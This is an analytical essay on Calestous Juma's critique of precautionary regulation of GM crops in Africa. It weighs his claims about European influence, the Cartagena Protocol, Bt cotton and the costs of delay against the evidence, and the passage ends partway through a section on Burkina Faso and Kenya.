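# Calestous Juma's critique of precautionary regulation, from GM crops to emerging technologies

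## Why did Juma oppose precautionary rules on GM crops?

Calestous Juma (1953–2017) was a Kenyan scholar of technology policy. He worked as a schoolteacher and then as a science journalist on Kenya's *Daily Nation* before earning a doctorate at the University of Sussex. In 1988 he founded the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, an independent institute that researches technology in development. He later became the first permanent executive secretary of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty on conserving species and sharing the benefits of genetic resources. He then moved to Harvard, where he taught and wrote about innovation in poor countries. After his time at the convention, he became a fierce critic of the biosafety treaty that governments attached to it.

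That treaty and the national laws that followed it govern transgenic, or genetically modified (GM), crops. Scientists create these crops by inserting genes, often from another species, into plants. Most GM crops tolerate a weedkiller or resist insects. Bt crops, for example, kill certain insect pests by making a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Farmers have grown GM crops on a large scale since 1996, but few of those farmers are African. In 2013 Juma told The Independent, in *Europe's GM stance denies Africa the right to feed itself*, that only four of the 28 countries then growing them were in Africa: South Africa, Burkina Faso, Egypt and Sudan. He put much of the blame on precautionary regulation, which he thought Europe had pressed on the continent. He accepted the need for safety rules, but wanted regulators to judge each crop on the evidence rather than treat the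 whole technology as suspect.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the view that protective measures may or should be taken against a possible serious harm before science has established it. Under the weak form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. It leaves open which measures they should take. The strong form forbids an action until someone has shown that it will do no harm. This puts the burden of proof on the innovator, who can never fully meet it because no experiment can rule out every harm.

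Juma chaired a Harvard conference on biotechnology in September 2000. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Conference on Biotechnology in the Global Economy* (2000), he told participants that there was no general agreement on what the precautionary principle meant or how different societies should apply it, and he asked whether it offered a new view of uncertainty or only complemented existing approaches. John Holdren of Harvard criticized the Wingspread statement, a version of the principle that calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm even before cause and effect are fully established, as a "prescription for paralysis". Carolyn Raffensperger, of the Science and Environmental Health Network, thought that the scale of human damage to the land made precaution unavoidable, and wanted a technology's proponents to bear the burden of proof. By 2013, Juma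 had reached his own judgment on the principle.

Juma objected that precautionary rules invite regulators to ban a crop because it poses a hazard, without going on to assess the risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how severe the harm is in actual use. *Risk Assessment and Precaution in the Biosafety Protocol* (Hill, Johnston and Sendashonga, 2004) gives a well-known example. A laboratory study established a hazard by showing that high doses of the toxin in Bt maize poison monarch butterflies. A later assessment found that butterflies in real fields meet far less of the toxin, and that the risk there is probably not significant. A regulator who considered only the first study would ban the maize.

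### How European caution reached Africa

Juma gives his fullest account of this history in *Global Risks of Rejecting Agricultural Biotechnology* (2014), an article he wrote after the seed company Monsanto approached him. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would seek to suspend new GM authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Mad cow disease in Britain and dioxin contamination in Belgium had already shaken public trust in food regulators. According to Juma, the EU then used its influence to persuade its trading partners to adopt similar procedures. African countries leaned towards the stricter European model because they traded mainly with Europe, while their links with the United States were largely through food aid. He told The Independent more bluntly that Europe had told African governments it would import none of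 their agricultural products if they grew GM crops. He also said that European money reached Africa through the UN and brought highly restrictive biosafety rules with it.

The declarations differ slightly from his summary. eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces the five states' text, in which the suspension lasts only until the missing rules are in place. It also includes a statement by seven other states, among them Germany, Spain and Sweden, that they intended to authorise no GM product until it had been shown to have no adverse effect on health and the environment. This is almost word for word the strong form of the precautionary principle. Juma left it out, although it would have supported his case better than the declaration he cited. The pressure for a halt came from national governments. The European Commission did not see a general suspension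 as the way forward, according to CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* (1999).

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The European side denied that a moratorium existed. In 2006 the WTO panel found that one had existed in practice and had caused undue delay, as Oliva and Zarrilli explain in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (2007). The panel gave no opinion on whether GM products were safe. Juma called the findings largely procedural, which is a fair description of the ruling on delay. But the panel also examined bans that individual European states had placed on products the EU had already approved, and it held that none of them rested on a proper risk assessment. According to the summary on InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties, the record also did not show that there was too little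 evidence to carry out such an assessment. Juma did not use this part of the ruling, although it was close to his own complaint.

Juma cited no specific letter or meeting as evidence of diplomatic pressure on Africa. At the 2000 conference, the economist Jeffrey Sachs similarly attributed African reluctance mainly to Europe's influence and its role as a donor, but several participants disputed his remarks about European motives. The United States told the WTO panel that the moratorium had contributed to restrictions in some developing countries, but it was a party to the case. The timing also complicates the claim, because South Africa passed its GM law in 1997 and Zimbabwe extended its Research Act to biotechnology in 1998, both before the five-state declaration. *Freedom to Innovate* (Juma and Serageldin, 2008), the report of an African Union panel that Juma co-chaired, gives these dates.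 It also describes a model law that African ministers agreed in 2001, with biosafety rules beyond those in the treaty. The report confirms part of the account of outside funding, since a UN Environment Programme project helped Cameroon, Kenya and Uganda develop their biosafety laws. European influence probably mattered, but African governments were also acting on their own initiative.

Juma used Kenya as an example. Under section 52 of Kenya Law's *Biosafety Act* (2009), anyone who imports, releases, sells or does laboratory work with a GM organism without approval faces a fine of up to 20 million shillings, up to ten years in prison, or both. In *Persecuting Biotechnology*, a January 2013 blog post for the Belfer Center, Juma cited the ten-year term as a sign that early rules were based on an assumption of catastrophe. Yet developers of GM crops had been eagerly awaiting the law, according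 to *Kenyan President Signs Biosafety Bill* (2009) by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology. In *Developing a Biosafety Law* (2018), ISAAA AfriCenter thanks a "Biosafety Bill Consortium" for its work towards enactment. Developers had reason to want the Act because, along with the penalties, it gave applicants a decision within 150 days of a complete application, reasons for any refusal and a right of appeal.

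### The argument

Juma argued that refusing a technology also carries risks. In 2013 he wrote that restrictions had led countries to give up the benefits of GM crops before anyone had assessed them, and that this created a new kind of risk, the forgone benefit, which is the good a technology would have done if nobody had delayed or banned it. He thought the Cartagena Protocol and its supplementary treaty on liability ignored this risk. The 2014 article ends with a stronger claim, that "not adopting agricultural biotechnology carries more risks than adopting it in time".

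This is a very good argument against the strong form of the principle. If the mere possibility of serious harm is enough to forbid an action, and a ban might itself cause serious harm, then the principle also forbids the ban and gives no guidance. The weak form avoids this problem because it requires measures to be cost-effective, which rules out a ban that does more harm than it prevents. A defender of precaution can still reply that a ban is easier to undo than the spread of a gene. A government can lift a ban next year, but it cannot remove a gene that has spread into wild plants, and Hill and colleagues cite a review which concluded that nobody can practically control gene flow between compatible plants growing together. But a gene can spread without doing damage. A gene for insect resistance may give a wild plant an advantage, whereas a gene for weedkiller tolerance does nothing for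 a plant that nobody sprays. A ban can also do irreversible harm if it leads to a lost harvest and people go hungry. So the question has to be argued crop by crop, which is roughly what Juma wanted.

He then argued that refusing GM crops is riskier where food is scarce, while rich countries with secure food supplies can safely wait. His most striking example was the drought of 2001–02, when 15 million Africans faced desperate shortages while Zimbabwe and Zambia turned away shipments of GM maize, fearing that people would plant the kernels instead of eating them. Juma and Serageldin note, however, that Zimbabwe allowed GM food aid in milled form, which nobody can plant. At least there, milling could make relief compatible with precaution. Juma also admitted that poverty can make a new technology riskier, because poor countries may lack the training and monitoring it needs. He gave the example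 of pesticides, where poor training had led to poisonings, contaminated food and resistant pests. His argument most directly implies that African governments should weigh their own risks instead of borrowing Europe's estimate of them, but it doesn't imply that they should always approve the technology.

Juma also argued that biosafety laws punish people who introduce a technology improperly but do not hold anyone accountable for blocking a useful one. This gives officials a reason to refuse, since approving a crop that turns out badly could end a career, while refusing one that would have worked has no visible consequences. Kenya's Biosafety Act partly supports his point. Section 16 protects the regulator's board and staff from personal liability for anything they do in good faith, and the offences in section 52 do not include wrongful refusal. But section 17 leaves the authority itself liable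 for injuries caused by its use of its powers, and a dissatisfied applicant can appeal to a special board and then to the High Court. A farmer who never learns that the seed existed has no practical remedy. Juma made the same complaint about campaigners, where I think most readers will find it weaker, since campaigners can only try to influence decisions that governments make. He asked countries to review their laws but did not propose penalties for opposing a technology.

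Juma's last argument was aimed at critics who say that a few large corporations control biotechnology. He answered that their own campaigns had made regulation so demanding that only large corporations could afford to comply. This is plausible, because a safety file costs about the same whether the seed will sell across a continent or in one district, so the expense weighs most on small firms and public institutes. The Cartagena Protocol also allows an importing country to make the exporter carry out the risk assessment and pay for it. Juma's examples were a pest-resistant black-eyed pea in Nigeria and a disease-resistant banana in Uganda, both developed by African scientists and both, he said, held back by restrictive rules. He gave no figures for the cost of approval in the 2013 post. Regulation can also be burdensome without a precautionary regime. Canada was among the countries that resisted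 precautionary wording when governments negotiated the Protocol, yet at the 2000 conference the genetic engineer Alan McHughen described the almost excessive paperwork it had demanded for a GM flax that differed from a conventional variety only in tolerating weedkiller residues in the soil.

### What the Cartagena Protocol permits

Much of this argument depends on what the treaty lets governments do, and Juma gave conflicting accounts of this. In 2013 he called the Protocol an "anti-science treaty" that allows governments to ban biotechnology products "without any evidence of harm", based only on expressions of concern. In 2014 he wrote that hypothetical hazards are enough for a ban, as are public perceptions under the precautionary principle. According to the 2008 African Union report, however, an importing country must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment, and may refuse a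 shipment if the assessment does not allay concerns about possible harm.

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000, and it entered into force in September 2003. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) covers "living modified organisms". It sets different rules for organisms that will enter the environment, such as seed for planting, and for those that people will eat, feed to animals or process, such as grain.

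An exporter of GM seed must notify the importing country before the first shipment, and the country then has 270 days to decide whether to accept it. Article 10.1 requires the decision to accord with Article 15, under which the importing country must ensure that a scientifically sound risk assessment is carried out. An annex sets out the steps: identify the new traits that might do harm, estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and combine the two into an overall risk. The country must give reasons for a refusal. Under Article 10.6, a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of the potential harm "shall not prevent" the country from taking a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. A government may therefore refuse a crop that nobody has shown to be harmful, but only after a risk assessment.

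For grain, however, the Protocol does not itself require a risk assessment for every refusal of a food cargo. Article 11.8 repeats the wording on uncertainty, but Article 15 requires countries to ensure a risk assessment only for decisions under Article 10. A country may decide on food and feed imports under its domestic rules, provided that these are consistent with the Protocol's objective. A developing country without such rules may declare that it will base its decisions on a risk assessment and make them within 270 days.

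The Protocol's text supports the African Union report on GM seed, which is the case the report was describing and the one that matters most for whether African farmers can grow these crops. Juma's phrase "without any evidence of harm" is defensible if he meant without proof of harm, but his claim that a government needs only to express concern is wrong for seed. The claim is much closer to correct for food imports, though most African governments have other obligations there. WTO members must base food-safety restrictions on a risk assessment, or meet the conditions for provisional measures where the evidence is insufficient, and the Protocol's preamble leaves existing treaty duties intact. Juma also overstated the contrast in his account of WTO practice, writing that it allows restrictions when there is sufficient scientific evidence of harm without mentioning provisional measures. The refusals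 of food aid in the 2001–02 drought came before the Protocol was in force, so they cannot have depended on it.

Article 10.5 of the Cartagena Protocol fits Juma's complaint better than any provision he quoted. Under it, a government that misses the 270-day deadline for deciding on an import has not consented to it, so the seed stays out. A country can therefore keep a crop out for years by never deciding, which is roughly how the European moratorium worked.

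The Protocol also makes precaution a right rather than a duty, as Hill and colleagues stress. Two of the three worked for the convention's secretariat, so they had some stake in the treaty's reputation, but the treaty's wording supports them. They see no conflict between risk assessment and precaution, because the assessment describes a risk and precaution is an attitude that decision-makers take towards it. They reject the demand for complete certainty of safety because it would make every assessment pointless. One of them, Cyrie Sendashonga, later sat on Juma's African Union panel. The Protocol allows a government to assess a Bt maize, judge the risk acceptable and approve it. Kenya's Act even lets the regulator skip the assessment for some applications, including imports and releases, where experience already shows no significant risk. Juma was right to say in 2013 that the treaty "empowers"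 governments to ban, but whether they used that power badly is a question about the governments rather than the treaty.

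## What balance between precaution and experimentation did he propose?

Juma wanted regulators to let a technology go ahead in steps and to revise the rules as evidence came in. He set out this approach in a 2008 African Union report on biotechnology and used history to defend it in a 2016 book about resistance to new technologies. In both works he left more room for precaution than his attacks on European GM policy suggest, but he didn't say exactly when a regulator should stop an experiment.

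### Co-evolutionary regulation

Juma and Serageldin describe a "co-evolutionary" approach, in which governments develop safety standards alongside the technology. In the past, they write, governments sometimes set rules only after a product went on sale. They see the newer approach in American and European regulation of biotechnology, mobile phones and nanotechnology, and say it tilts the balance towards public safety. In return, they argue, regulators must keep the rules flexible and predictable, and must not hinder innovation unless "the balance of evidence points to possible harm".

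If a public institute developed a virus-resistant cassava, a regulator following this approach might allow it first in a greenhouse, then in a small fenced plot, and use the results to decide whether farmers may plant it and on what conditions. The panel did not spell out such stages, but its recommendations suggest them. In Recommendation 12, it asks African governments to build their own scientific capacity to assess risks and to make it easier to get approval for field and clinical trials. In Recommendation 13, it asks them to regulate case by case under internationally agreed rules, so that they promote innovation while protecting health and the environment.

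The panel justified the push for trials by citing a consensus among researchers that there was no compelling evidence of harm from approved GM foods. That is good evidence about those foods but a poor guide to untested crops, so judging those crops depends mostly on the case-by-case rule. The panel also criticised "broad-brush" laws that treat a laboratory sample, a bag of seed and a sack of grain alike. Its example, Zimbabwe's milling rule for food aid, was an odd choice because that rule separates food from seed, the kind of distinction the panel wanted.

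Juma wrote the report with a 14-member panel that included Tewolde Egziabher of Ethiopia's Environmental Protection Authority, a leading advocate of strict biosafety law. Tewolde's presence may help explain why the report presents co-evolution as improving safety, whereas Juma's articles of 2013 and 2014 focus on what is lost by refusing new technologies.

Regulators also have much more to do under co-evolution than under a ban, because somebody has to design the trials, read the results and rewrite the rules. The panel reported that Egypt had 10,000 full-time researchers and South Africa 13,000, while no other African Union country had recorded more than 3,200 in a 1999 survey. It wanted countries to pool their expertise by region. Until they do, a small country may have to either trust a foreign assessment or wait, and waiting is then more reasonable than Juma usually acknowledged.

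### Resistance as fear of loss

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016) extended the argument to 600 years of disputes over technology, using nine cases: coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, farm machinery, electricity, mechanical refrigeration, recorded music, transgenic crops and a genetically engineered salmon. His main claim is that people resist loss rather than novelty. He told Spooner, in *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, that they may fear losing income, identity, power or their view of the world, with or without evidence. In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), he added that opposition grows when people expect a small group to take the benefits while everyone shares the risks, or when they expect the risks to come before the benefits.

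Margarine is his clearest case of an established industry using the law against a rival. American dairy producers persuaded five states to make manufacturers dye imitation butter pink. According to a review in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine, the industry also pressed the president of Iowa State College to suppress a pamphlet on margarine's safety that the future Nobel laureate Theodore Schultz had written with colleagues. Juma told Spooner that opponents of new products have often demanded proof of safety in order to block them. This adds a political reason to distrust the strong form of the precautionary principle, because if the law requires proof that nobody can supply, established firms can use it against any newcomer.

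Juma thought regulation could help innovation as well as hinder it. He credits regulation and new standards with many of the advances that gave consumers safe refrigeration, in a passage from page 198 of his book that Cochrane quotes in *Enemies of Innovation*. Refrigeration is probably the book's best example of co-evolution, because the rules and the machines improved together.

Juma thought that more information would not always win people over, and that scientific evidence might even harden opposition if it did not address the underlying loss. He instead proposed "inclusive" innovation, and called for society to keep the future open by experimenting inclusively and transparently (p. 316). In Thought Economics' *Why we embrace and resist innovation*, he explained that he meant a wider sharing of both risks and benefits, not equality, which he thought hard to achieve. He told Spooner that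 much of Africa's opposition to transgenic crops came from a feeling of exclusion, because others had developed the products without local input.

### Automation, AI and gene editing

Juma's remarks on artificial intelligence are brief and mostly concern jobs. He opened his World Economic Forum article with a disagreement over whether AI could be one of the biggest existential threats. Bill Gates and Elon Musk thought it could, and Eric Horvitz, then head of research at Microsoft, did not. Juma took neither side and used the dispute to introduce his view that societies tend to reject technologies that substitute for people's humanity and embrace those that augment it.

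Juma told Spooner that machines could now learn some tasks faster than society could retrain the workers they displaced. He said this situation was largely unprecedented and that technologies would need to be "governed differently", but he did not say how. He noted that Gates and the astronomer Martin Rees were urging caution about AI, and said the point was to find a new way of living with the technology, not to oppose it. He complained to Thought Economics that governments had tended to wait until they saw the effects of a new technology, and said they should be more proactive. In *Jobs and Robots*, published a month before his death, Juma (2017) attributed job gains and losses to the business models built around a technology rather than to any single technology.

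His strongest warning was about synthetic biology and gene editing. On page 284 of the book he wrote that policymakers would have to weigh their "potentially extraordinary benefits" against "the risk of catastrophic consequences". Three years earlier he had criticised Kenya's biosafety law for assuming catastrophe. The two positions are compatible if regulators judge each technology separately, because by 2016 farmers had been growing transgenic crops for two decades, while gene editing had no comparable record. But the warning commits him to taking some harms seriously before they happen.

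### Does a demand for evidence leave room for precaution?

Juma addressed this balance most directly on page 252, in a passage that Adam Thierer, an American advocate of light regulation, quotes in his 2016 review for the Technology Liberation Front. Juma asks for a clear distinction between hazards and risks. He accepts that the law must deal with hazards, but prefers flexible standards with continuous safety assessment to "rigid laws whose adoption needs to be guided by evidence of harm". The wording is awkward, but he most likely means that a rigid law, such as a ban, needs evidence of harm, while a flexible standard can come earlier.

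On that reading, regulators have a good deal of room for precaution. They could limit the size of a trial, require monitoring or demand a buffer strip around a field without first showing that the crop does damage. The African Union panel also set a low threshold, asking only that the evidence point to *possible* harm. The laboratory study of Bt maize and monarch butterflies would arguably meet that test. It would not justify a ban in Juma's view, but it would justify keeping plantings small until someone had assessed the risk in real fields. The panel went further on bioterrorism, telling governments to prepare and test contingency plans before any attack.

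In *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, Todt and Luján (2014) come from the other side of the debate but reach a conclusion compatible with Juma's. They conclude that precaution does not necessarily curtail innovation, and that much depends on which version of it a regulator applies. The OECD similarly advises governments to ask how and under what conditions to use a technology, not just whether to allow it.

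Timing is a bigger problem for Juma. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate, concrete and private, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. Evidence of benefit therefore usually arrives first, so a regulator who follows the balance of evidence will lean towards approving even a dangerous product in its early years.

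Refrigeration, one of Juma's nine technologies, illustrates this. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants because they were cheap, non-toxic and did not burn, as BRINK News recounts. The same stability that made them safe in a kitchen let them reach the stratosphere, where they damaged the ozone layer. No trial of a refrigerator could have revealed that. Governments still acted soon enough after the early warnings to prevent much worse damage, so revising the rules in the light of evidence did work, though late. It might not work for an engineered organism that spreads by itself. Regulators of such products need a rule for how much evidence to require before release, and Juma did not supply one. Thierer also found Juma vague about where to draw the line, but he worried that the vagueness would let in too much precaution.

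### Do the historical cases show that resistance is usually mistaken?

Seven of the nine technologies had clearly prevailed by the time Juma wrote, while the disputes over transgenic crops and the salmon continued. This is weak evidence that resistance is usually mistaken, because he included no product that society resisted and later abandoned as too harmful. Readers can learn from his cases how established interests fight a new product, but not how often the objectors are right.

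A technology's success also does not prove its opponents wrong. A dairy farmer who expected margarine to cut into his income had judged his own interests correctly, even if the public gained from cheaper food. Objections that led to better safety standards may have helped the product succeed.

Juma could fairly reply that he never claimed to measure how often resistance to innovation is mistaken. On page 6 he calls the moral, health and environmental concerns "genuine", while arguing that socioeconomic interests often lie behind them. He also told Thought Economics that he did not accept that society should always innovate. But he goes beyond describing how people resist when he writes, on page 289, that the biggest risk in suppressing innovation is that it strengthens the defenders of the status quo. To support that ranking, he would have had to compare this risk with the harm done by products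 that governments failed to suppress.

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has documented many such products. For its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on environmental, occupational and consumer hazards traced when the first warnings appeared, how people used or ignored them, and what followed. A second volume added leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and the insecticide DDT. A later chapter found that, in virtually all the cases it reviewed, the agency's contributors judged that industries had considered it profitable to continue with potentially harmful products.

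This fits Juma's account of innovators and incumbents better than it might seem to. An established industry that will use safety law against a new competitor will also fight it when it threatens the industry's own product. Juma similarly accused fossil fuel companies of resisting renewable energy. In a defence of precaution, Stirling (2016) concludes that regulators should scrutinise claimed benefits as closely as alleged risks.

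The agency's cases are one-sided too, but in the opposite direction from Juma's. In every case in the first volume, warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

### Counting false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tried to fill that gap in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner later retold the work for the agency's second volume in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases of alleged false alarms. They accepted an allegation only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the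 risk did not exist. To decide, they turned first to international scientific panels, then to national bodies, and then to journals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | GM organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
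| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count shows that critics of regulation often made poor accusations, listing acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer among the supposed scares. But four out of 88 is not the error rate of precautionary regulation, because the 88 are accusations rather than a sample of regulations, and the researchers could not settle the largest group of cases. If a quarter of those proved unfounded, and governments had acted on them, the number of false alarms would triple.

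Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also criticised the group of "real" risks, objecting that the researchers had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. By these criteria, he argued, even a nonexistent risk could count as real. The list partly supports him, since it counts monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American regulators class as generally safe, as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that the sorting involves judgement and that others might reach a different number, but they published their verdicts so that others could check them.

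The count also fits Juma's complaint badly. Two of the four false alarms did not involve blocking a technology. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 officials had farmers plant extra maize against a blight that did not return on a large scale. The researchers excluded the long halt in American nuclear construction partly because it was only a de facto moratorium. That rule would also exclude Europe's halt on GM approvals, however much harm it did. Yet they included American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food, so they did not apply the rule consistently.

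Food irradiation is the example on the list closest to the forgone benefit that Juma described. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that it was safe at moderate doses, and the US Department of Agriculture estimated its benefits at more than twice its costs. Hansen and Tickner play down the loss because better hygiene could have prevented much of the same illness. Juma's argument can usefully be tested the same way, because delaying a technology does the most harm where people have no good substitute for it.

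### Public scepticism and consent

Alex Trembath defended public scepticism in *Change's Challengers*, a friendly review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. His employer, the Breakthrough Institute, gave Juma an award in 2017. Trembath argued that most people in modern societies live far from where others design and make the things they use, so it is inevitable and appropriate for them to question new products. He thought their case was stronger when nobody had consulted them. He accepted that such questioning would delay some useful technologies a little.

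Other reviewers made related criticisms. The *Regulation* reviewer admired the case studies but found the political theory thin, because Juma explains why a dairy lobby opposes margarine but not why so many people who stand to gain from an innovation also oppose it. Cochrane thought that Juma neglected consumer choice. Some opponents of GM food mainly want labels so that they can avoid it, and some want a ban because the crops spread beyond the fields of those who chose them. Bates (2016) complained that Juma left out the broad change in European attitudes to innovation that began about 300 years ago. The omission matters because Juma told Spooner that the dynamics of resistance had hardly changed in six centuries, and it is doubtful that rulers who banned coffee houses because people talked politics in them can help explain the decisions of regulators who have toxicology laboratories.

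Trembath's objection is easier to answer from Juma's text than the others are. Juma rejected the idea that opponents are ignorant, and the African Union panel had already called for governments to put campaign groups and lay members on official scientific committees. The two still differ on why consultation matters. Juma told Thought Economics that excluding people from decisions about risks and benefits is "not a good way to win their support", which treats consultation largely as a means to acceptance. Trembath holds that the public is entitled to its doubts whether or not it comes to accept the technology. This difference matters in practice when a government consults its farmers properly and they still refuse the seed. Juma believed that society need not always innovate, which implies that the government should respect the farmers' answer, at least until new evidence gives them a reason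 to reconsider.

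## Did precaution cost African farmers what he said it did?

Juma's complaint about Africa depends on two claims: that GM crops would have helped farmers there, and that precautionary regulation kept the crops from them. The evidence for the first is fairly good, at least for insect-resistant crops in their early years. The second is true in some cases, but GM seed also failed to reach African farmers, or disappointed those who got it, for reasons that had little to do with regulation.

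Juma and Gordon (2015), in *Taking Root*, gathered the evidence that farmers benefit from GM crops, which they called one option among many and not a "silver bullet". Most of the African food crops they described were still in field trials, so they relied heavily on evidence from cotton, above all in India.

### Bt cotton in India

Juma and Gordon reported that Bt cotton had raised Indian smallholders' yields per acre by 24% and their profits by 50%. The figures come from *Are the economic benefits of Bt cotton sustainable?* (Kathage and Qaim, 2011), which draws on surveys of 533 cotton farmers between 2002 and 2008. Farmers who adopt a new seed early may already have better land or more skill, so simply comparing them with their neighbours could overstate the seed's effect. Kathage and Qaim used a fixed-effects model, which essentially compares each farm with itself as it changes seed. This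 removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as soil quality, but not necessarily of changes that coincide with the switch, such as a farmer taking more care of an expensive crop. They found no sign that the gains were fading, and estimated that Bt cotton had raised household consumption by 18% in 2006–2008.

Juma and Gordon also noted that India's average cotton yield rose from 308 kilograms per hectare in 2001–02 to 560 after Bt cotton arrived. The seed can't explain most of that increase, because a 24% gain on 308 kilograms gives about 382, even if every farmer adopts the seed.

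Kranthi and Stone (2020), in *Long-term impacts of Bt cotton in India*, looked for the rest of the explanation in 20 years of national and state data. They found that yields rose with fertiliser and other inputs but corresponded poorly to the spread of Bt cotton. In *A Long-term Analysis of a Controversial GMO Crop*, Stone writes that yields jumped in 2003–04, before most farmers had the new seed. Pesticide use fell at first, but the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that Bt cotton was meant to kill, became resistant, and sap-sucking insects such as aphids multiplied. Farmers ended up spending much more on insecticide than before Bt cotton, according to Washington University's *Long-term analysis shows GM cotton no match for insects in India* (2020).

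According to ISAAA's *Bt Cotton Adoption in India Impacts Yields, Profits, and Living Standards* (2020), Qaim replied that his farm-level data were more precise for 2002–2008 and showed insecticide quantities falling by more than 40%. He is probably right about those years, because a 24% effect can easily be lost in a national average that also reflects changes in weather and fertiliser. But his survey ended in 2008, so he cannot use it to answer Kranthi and Stone about what happened later. Subramanian (2023), who had published with Qaim on the early gains, studied one Indian district over the following decade and found that Bt cotton yields had stagnated and that the seed had no effect on profits. He also cites studies from China that found lasting benefits. The gains also varied by place. *Adopting Hybrid Bt Cotton* found lower insecticide costs in three northern Indian states but higher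 yields only in Rajasthan.

The 24% and 50% figures are therefore good estimates of Indian smallholders' gains in the first six years, but not of a permanent benefit. A country that kept Bt cotton out may have missed several years of larger harvests, rather than a quarter of every later harvest.

The hunger figures probably also overstate the effect of GM crops. Juma and Gordon report that about 8% of Indian households growing Bt cotton were short of food, against 20% of households that did not grow it. The study they cite estimated that if the remaining households switched, the share short of food would fall by only 15–20%, so most of the gap probably reflects other differences between the two groups.

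### What a delay costs

Economists have to model what a delay costs because they can't survey harvests of a crop that farmers are not allowed to plant. Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017) did this in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* for insect-resistant maize in Kenya, disease-resistant cooking banana in Uganda, and insect-resistant cowpea (the black-eyed pea Juma discussed) in Benin, Niger and Nigeria.

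Wesseler and colleagues took yield gains from earlier studies: 12.5% for cowpea, about 13% for maize and 20% for banana. They assumed that adoption would rise gradually to 40% over 20 years, and discounted future gains at 4% a year. They then used a model of supply and demand to estimate the value of the larger harvests to farmers, who gain because each tonne costs less to grow, and to consumers, who gain because food becomes cheaper. To this they added the value of better nutrition, measured by stunting (children being far too short for their age) and valued at $1,000 per stunted child. They estimated the effect on stunting in two ways, which gives the ranges below.

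| Country and crop | One-year delay ($ million) | Ten-year delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, cowpea | 2.0–2.4 | 17–20 |
| Niger, cowpea | 14.8–14.9 | 124–126 |
| Nigeria, cowpea | 33–47 | 279–392 |
| Kenya, maize | 22–50 | 184–419 |
| Uganda, banana | 57–97 | 479–819 |

The nutrition estimates are the least certain. One method assumes that if the extra maize supplies 10% of the food energy a person needs, stunting falls by about 10%. On that assumption, a one-year delay costs Kenya $31 million in worse nutrition. The same loss is $3 million under the other method, which uses published research on what reduces child undernutrition.

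Wesseler and colleagues also estimated that a one-year delay to cowpea in Nigeria would cause between 100 and 3,000 deaths. They wrote that Kenya could in theory have saved 440 to 4,000 lives by adopting GM maize in 2006, and Uganda 500 to 5,500 by introducing a banana resistant to the fungal disease black sigatoka in 2007. They describe the Ugandan figure as a total for the past decade, but elsewhere say that their death tolls are for a one-year delay, so the period it covers is unclear.

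The Ugandan estimate has a worse problem, because it counts the lives that banana could have saved from the moment it entered its first field trial. According to the paper, the trials began in 2007, and Wesseler and colleagues could not find out what had happened to the banana since. The cowpea figures also look too high, because they are based on people eating 25% more cowpea after a yield gain of 12.5%. On the other hand, Wesseler and colleagues left out the value of cowpea's protein and the health benefits of spraying less.

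Their model also supports waiting more strongly than the death tolls suggest. A regulator who waits may learn more about the risks, so a delay can be worthwhile even if the harm it guards against is smaller than the benefit it postpones. In the main scenario, a feared harm worth about 68% of the benefit is enough to justify waiting. Wesseler and colleagues see this as a weakness that opponents exploit by raising doubts just before a decision. But they also found that the sooner new evidence will arrive, the stronger the case for waiting. They did not estimate whether the real harm is close to the threshold. That seems very unlikely for Bt maize, which South Africans had been growing since 1998.

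Nigerian farmers began planting the cowpea in June 2021, four years later than Wesseler and colleagues had expected. *Opportunities for Orphan Crops* estimates its total value to Nigeria at $336 million, about half the $710 million that Wesseler and colleagues estimated for farmers and consumers together. It projects that producers will receive more than three-quarters of the gain, whereas Wesseler and colleagues estimated that consumers would gain twice as much as producers. Early growers reported higher yields and less spraying, but this evidence is anecdotal. The delay probably caused a large loss, but the precise figures, especially the estimates of deaths, deserve little confidence.

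### Burkina Faso and Kenya

Juma and Gordon presented Burkina Faso as an African success. In 2009 its farmers planted 125,000 hectares of Bt cotton, and households that grew it produced about 18.2% more than those growing conventional cotton and earned a profit of $39 per hectare. The government had approved the crop, and farmers had reliable credit to buy the seed.

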